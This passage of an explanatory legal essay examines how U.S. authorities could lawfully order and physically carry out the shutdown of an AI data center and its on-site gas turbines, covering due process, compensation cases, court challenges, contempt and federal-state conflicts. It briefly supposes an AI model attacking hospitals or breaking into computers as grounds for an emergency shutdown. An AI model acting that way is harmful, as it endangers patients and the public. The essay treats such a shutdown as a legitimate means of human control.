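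Attackers could target a shutdown switch. In the same debate in which Ward supported new clause 12, several MPs warned that China could use hidden kill switches in imported communications equipment to disable buses or parts of the energy grid. An attacker who broke into a government channel connected to every large data center could do even more damage. The safest design is probably for an official to telephone the site, staff to confirm the order through a separate channel, and someone in the building to turn the machines off by hand. This would take minutes longer than using a remote switch, but it would remove the risk of an attacker gaining control of one.

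## What courts require, what owners are owed and who carries out the order

Any shutdown order in the United States must satisfy the Constitution, whether it is issued under an old law or a new one written for AI. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process, or to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rules to states, counties and cities. The owner of a dangerous plant can rarely use these rules to prevent a shutdown, but they affect when the owner gets a hearing and who bears the cost.

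### When the hearing can come afterward

Due process ordinarily requires the government to offer some kind of hearing before it takes away significant property. Courts make an exception for emergencies. A leading case on closing an industrial site is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), in which the Supreme Court ruled for the government.

The case concerned a 1977 law on surface coal mining. Congress passed it five years after a dam holding back mine waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and killed more than 120 people. Under the law, if a federal inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm, the Interior Secretary must immediately order all or part of the mine to shut down.

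A federal judge in Virginia had blocked these orders. Inspectors had issued three against one company that did not survive an appeal within the agency, and the judge considered the criteria too subjective. The Supreme Court thought the three reversals showed that the appeals worked. It upheld the orders because of four features of the law:

1. The orders dealt with dangers that required swift action.
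2. The criteria were specific enough to limit officials' discretion. A danger was imminent, for example, if a rational person would not stay exposed to it while the owner fixed the problem.
3. The owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. The Secretary had five days to answer a request for temporary relief, and an order expired after 30 days without a public hearing at or near the mine.
4. The owner could then go to court.

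The Court did not require every emergency law to have the same deadlines, and it noted that it had upheld vaguer criteria before. But it left open whether a pattern of arbitrary orders would change the result.

In 1985 a federal court in Virginia held that a coal company did not have to keep pursuing its case inside the agency after the five-day deadline had passed without an answer, according to ELR's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark*.

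An order to close a data center over a gas leak would easily meet the *Hodel* conditions. An emergency order over years of ordinary turbine exhaust would be harder to defend, because the government would have had time to hold a hearing first. A governor who closed a site to stop an AI model from attacking hospitals would be responding to a real emergency but relying on a vague phrase such as "public calamity," so the quality of the evidence and the speed of the later hearing would matter more.

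Unlike a mine owner, the owner of an AI model might be able to argue that a shutdown restricts speech as well as property rights. That could matter because the Court said a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned." The speech argument would be weak if the model was breaking into computers.

### A closed mine and a seized mine

Two Supreme Court cases from the Second World War show how compensation depends on what the government does with the property.

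On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. It wanted their equipment and skilled miners for copper and other metals the military needed. The mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The order lasted almost 33 months, and the government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won their claims.

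In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered closed during wartime. It held that the government had not taken the mines, because it had not occupied or used them and had no need for the gold. The Court treated the owners' losses as a side effect of lawful wartime regulation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure had much the same practical effect on the owners as a temporary seizure.

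The government treated coal mines differently. In 1943, President Roosevelt had the Interior Secretary take possession of most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. Each mine had to fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property," and its managers agreed to act as the government's agents. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking.

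The Pewee company still recovered only $2,241.26, for extra pay and benefits that the government had ordered, although its mine lost $36,128.96 in the five months of federal control. Compensation is usually based on the reasonable value of using the property, but the company had not asked for that.

If a federal official ordered a 500-megawatt off-grid campus to turn off its turbines for 30 days, the campus would lose $410 million to $490 million in revenue, by Cleanview's figures. Under *Central Eureka*, the government would probably not owe the owner compensation.

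That precedent is weaker in peacetime. Courts now usually weigh a regulation's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A company that obeyed every law but had to close because of a danger no legislature had addressed would have a better claim than one that built its plant without a permit and could hardly have expected to run it undisturbed. The law-abiding company's claim would be stronger if the closure were permanent. In 2002, however, the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

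If officials instead took over the power plant and ran it to supply the grid, *Pewee* would apply and the government would owe something like rent. Based on the estimate by Holbrook and colleagues, 500 megawatts of generation would cost about $2.5 billion to build. At 10% of that cost a year, the rent would be about $21 million a month. That is far less than the campus's lost revenue, and the owner would have to press a claim for the difference.

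The cases do not settle whether the government owes compensation when officials enter only to switch the machines off. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), perhaps the closest precedent, the Court awarded no compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Like the Army in that case, officials who stop a machine from doing harm are not using it themselves, so the government would probably owe nothing for a brief entry. The owner would have a stronger claim if officials occupied the site for months.

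Owners of plants that the government orders to run are usually better off than owners ordered to shut down, because Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act provides for payment and a utility can pass on its costs. A lawyer for Consumers Energy told the D.C. Circuit that keeping the Campbell coal plant available had cost a net $43 million, Canary Media reported. In *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, Danis (2026) put the cost at up to $180 million by March 2026 and noted that Midwestern electricity customers would pay it even if a court overturned the orders.

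An owner who thinks a shutdown order is unlawful should sue while it is in force. The Supreme Court noted in *Central Eureka* that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, not compensation. Federal law also bars most damages claims over officials' policy judgments.

### How an owner fights back

An owner can ask the agency to suspend its order, then ask a court for a stay or a temporary restraining order, and later for a preliminary injunction. Usually the order stays in force unless one of these requests succeeds. Recent disputes over federal energy orders give an idea of the timing:

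| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agency answers a request to reconsider | Campbell coal plant, second order | 135 days after the request |
| Judge rules on a temporary restraining order | Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Denied within 18 days of the request |
| Judge grants a preliminary injunction | Revolution Wind | 21 days after the order |
| | Empire Wind | 24 days after the order |
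| | Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 25 days after the order |
| Appeals court rules | Campbell coal plant, first order | Almost 16 months after the order |

When challengers go to the agency before going to court, the order can expire before the agency answers. The Department of Energy issued the second Campbell order in August 2025 and received a request to reconsider it on September 8. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) is dated January 21, about two months after the Campbell order expired. Rives (2026) reported that the first court hearing on any of these orders was on May 15, 2026.

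The wind farm owners did much better by going quickly to federal trial judges. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department ordered work on the wind farms to stop for 90 days, citing national security. Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, filed its challenge on January 1 and won an injunction on January 12, according to the National Wildlife Federation. It had also defeated an August 2025 order in about a month. The owner said the earlier pause cost more than $2 million a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge orders restart of Rhode Island offshore wind project*.

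In January, Judge Royce Lamberth lifted a stop-work order that the government had imposed on an offshore wind farm on security grounds. His reasons would matter to any official who wanted to close a data center on similar grounds. Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* reports that he faulted the government for waiting a month after it received the classified report behind the order. He also said that it had not adequately explained the danger or how stopping construction would reduce it, and that officials' public remarks suggested they simply disliked wind power. An AI company would look for similar remarks about itself. But a judge would be more cautious about lifting a shutdown order during an attack than about letting workers finish a wind farm.

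Owners can also argue that the agency has misread its powers, and this became easier in 2024. For 40 years, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An official would have the most trouble defending an order that stretched an old law to cover an AI model, for example one that relied on the claim that a power to "require" generation includes a power to forbid it.

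*Loper Bright* helps an owner less if Congress has clearly left a decision to the agency's judgment, or if the dispute is about facts, such as whether a catalyst has failed. State courts can follow their own rules on deferring to state agencies.

### When the owner ignores the order

Officials often avoid a confrontation by letting unpermitted generators run while the owner applies for permits. New Jersey did this at DataOne's data center in Vineland, which is to supply Microsoft with AI computing. The state inspected the site on July 29, 2026, and found dozens of large gas generators without air permits. In August the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the site and saw 45 of the 62 generators running.

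On September 22 the state fined DataOne $1.07 million and told it to get permits or stop. The state gave the company 45 days to comply and let the generators run in the meantime, according to Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*. DataOne disagreed with the finding but said it would apply for the permits. The site is designed for a maximum load of 350 megawatts, according to Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*. By Cleanview's figures, a data center that size would earn $1.07 million in under three hours.

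The 45-day deadline passed in early November. Residents allege in a class action that gas generators there run around the clock, according to a December 4 announcement by Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms bringing the case. If so, the deadline may have had little effect, though the company could have received permits by then.

Georgia regulators acted more firmly, and before the plant was running. In July they ordered a company installing off-grid generators for a data center near Social Circle to stop construction, as Kann (2026) reported in *Georgia agency orders data center’s ‘pop-up’ power plant to halt construction*. No computers lost power, which makes such an order easier to issue and obey.

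If an owner openly defies an agency's order, daily fines add up, but the agency generally has to ask a court to make the owner comply. The owner can sometimes argue in court that the order was invalid. Once a judge issues an injunction, the owner generally has to obey it until a court lifts it, even if the judge was wrong to issue it.

A judge can punish disobedience as contempt by fining the company or jailing its executives until they comply. The fines can grow faster than a data center's revenue. In 1988 a federal judge fined Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation order. The fines started at $100 and doubled every day, and the city council gave in as they approached $1 million a day. At that rate, the fine on day 20 would be about $52 million, more than a gigawatt AI campus earns in a day. However, an appeals court capped the Yonkers fines at $1 million a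 day, and a court could also cap a company's fines.

Federal marshals enforce federal court orders, while sheriffs or state police usually enforce state ones. The marshals belong to the Justice Department, which has sided with xAI in the Southaven case. If Judge Brown ordered the turbines off and xAI refused, the law would require the marshals to carry out her order even though the department had opposed it. Federal court rules also let a judge appoint someone else to do what a party refuses to do, at that party's expense. The judge could therefore hire an engineering company to stop the turbines and have marshals escort its staff.

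Officials normally need a warrant, another court order or the owner's consent to enter a business, but they can enter without any of these in an emergency.

### Who can stop the machines safely

A marshal or state trooper can enter the site but probably can't run a power plant. Closing a gas turbine's fuel valve puts out the flame almost immediately, and most turbines have an emergency stop button. Operators normally reduce the load first and let the turbine cool at idle for several minutes. Its oil pumps must keep running to protect the bearings, and some large rotors must keep turning slowly for hours or the shaft can bend. Cutting all power to the plant could therefore wreck the turbine.

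Stopping the turbines would also be only part of the job. At a site like Vantage's campus in Sterling, emergency diesel generators would normally start automatically after the turbines stopped, so someone would have to disable them first. Batteries would keep the computers running for at least a few minutes. Cooling and fire protection might still need power. Someone would also have to lock the fuel valves and breakers so staff could not restart everything after the officials left.

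The people best able to carry out a shutdown order already work at the site. When the government has taken over whole industries, it has relied on the owners' managers. Coal company officials ran their mines as federal agents in 1943, and in the steel seizure of 1952 the commerce secretary asked the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. An injunction would also bind employees and contractors who knew about it, so a turbine operator would have a strong personal reason to cooperate even if the company refused.

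If the staff still refused, the government could look for engineers at the turbine's manufacturer, a rental company or a utility that used the same model. Finding them, getting them to a remote site and letting them study the controls could take a day or more. Cutting power to the computers directly might be quicker. Some data halls have an emergency power-off control for firefighters, but many operators leave it out because an accidental press would be expensive.

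A utility has none of these problems with a customer that relies on the grid, because its own staff can open the breaker, often from a control room miles away. A legislature could give officials similar control over an off-grid campus by requiring a lockable main breaker that a fire official or utility worker could reach from outside the fence.

### When two governments disagree

Federal and state officials might give the same plant opposite orders. If the owner cannot obey both, a valid federal order prevails under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. The state can win by showing that the federal order exceeds the official's legal powers.

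A 2011 Washington state law required the last coal unit at the Centralia plant to stop burning coal by the end of 2025. But the Energy Department has ordered the plant to stay available, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The federal order overrides the state deadline while it is valid. If a court struck down the order on the same grounds as the Campbell order, the state requirement would apply again without a new vote or hearing.

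A data center owner could face conflicting orders if a state closed its turbines and the Energy Secretary ordered them to run during a shortage. Section 202(c)'s protection from liability under environmental laws does not cover a state fire official's closure order. The Secretary's order could still override the closure, but only if the owner could not obey both. If replacing a leaking pipe would satisfy the fire official by the evening, a judge would probably expect the owner to do that before restarting the turbines.

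The federal order would also prevail if a state wanted a plant to keep running after EPA had closed it, but the state could challenge the order in court, as states did over Revolution Wind. Spencer Fane's *Revolution Wind May Proceed with Its Offshore Wind Energy Project* quotes the January ruling, which granted Rhode Island and Connecticut their own injunction against the federal order in that case.

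A state has much more freedom if federal officials want a plant to run but have not ordered it to. The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits on power plants than EPA does, and a president's wish to build data centers faster does not override those limits because it is not law. Military work at the site would not automatically exempt it either, because states can usually apply their general laws to private federal contractors.

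Even if a court upholds a federal shutdown order, the government may lack the people to carry it out. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government cannot compel state officers to administer a federal program. If a governor opposed the shutdown, state police could not lawfully obstruct it, but they could decline to help. The federal government would then have to send its own officers, along with engineers who knew how to shut down the plant.
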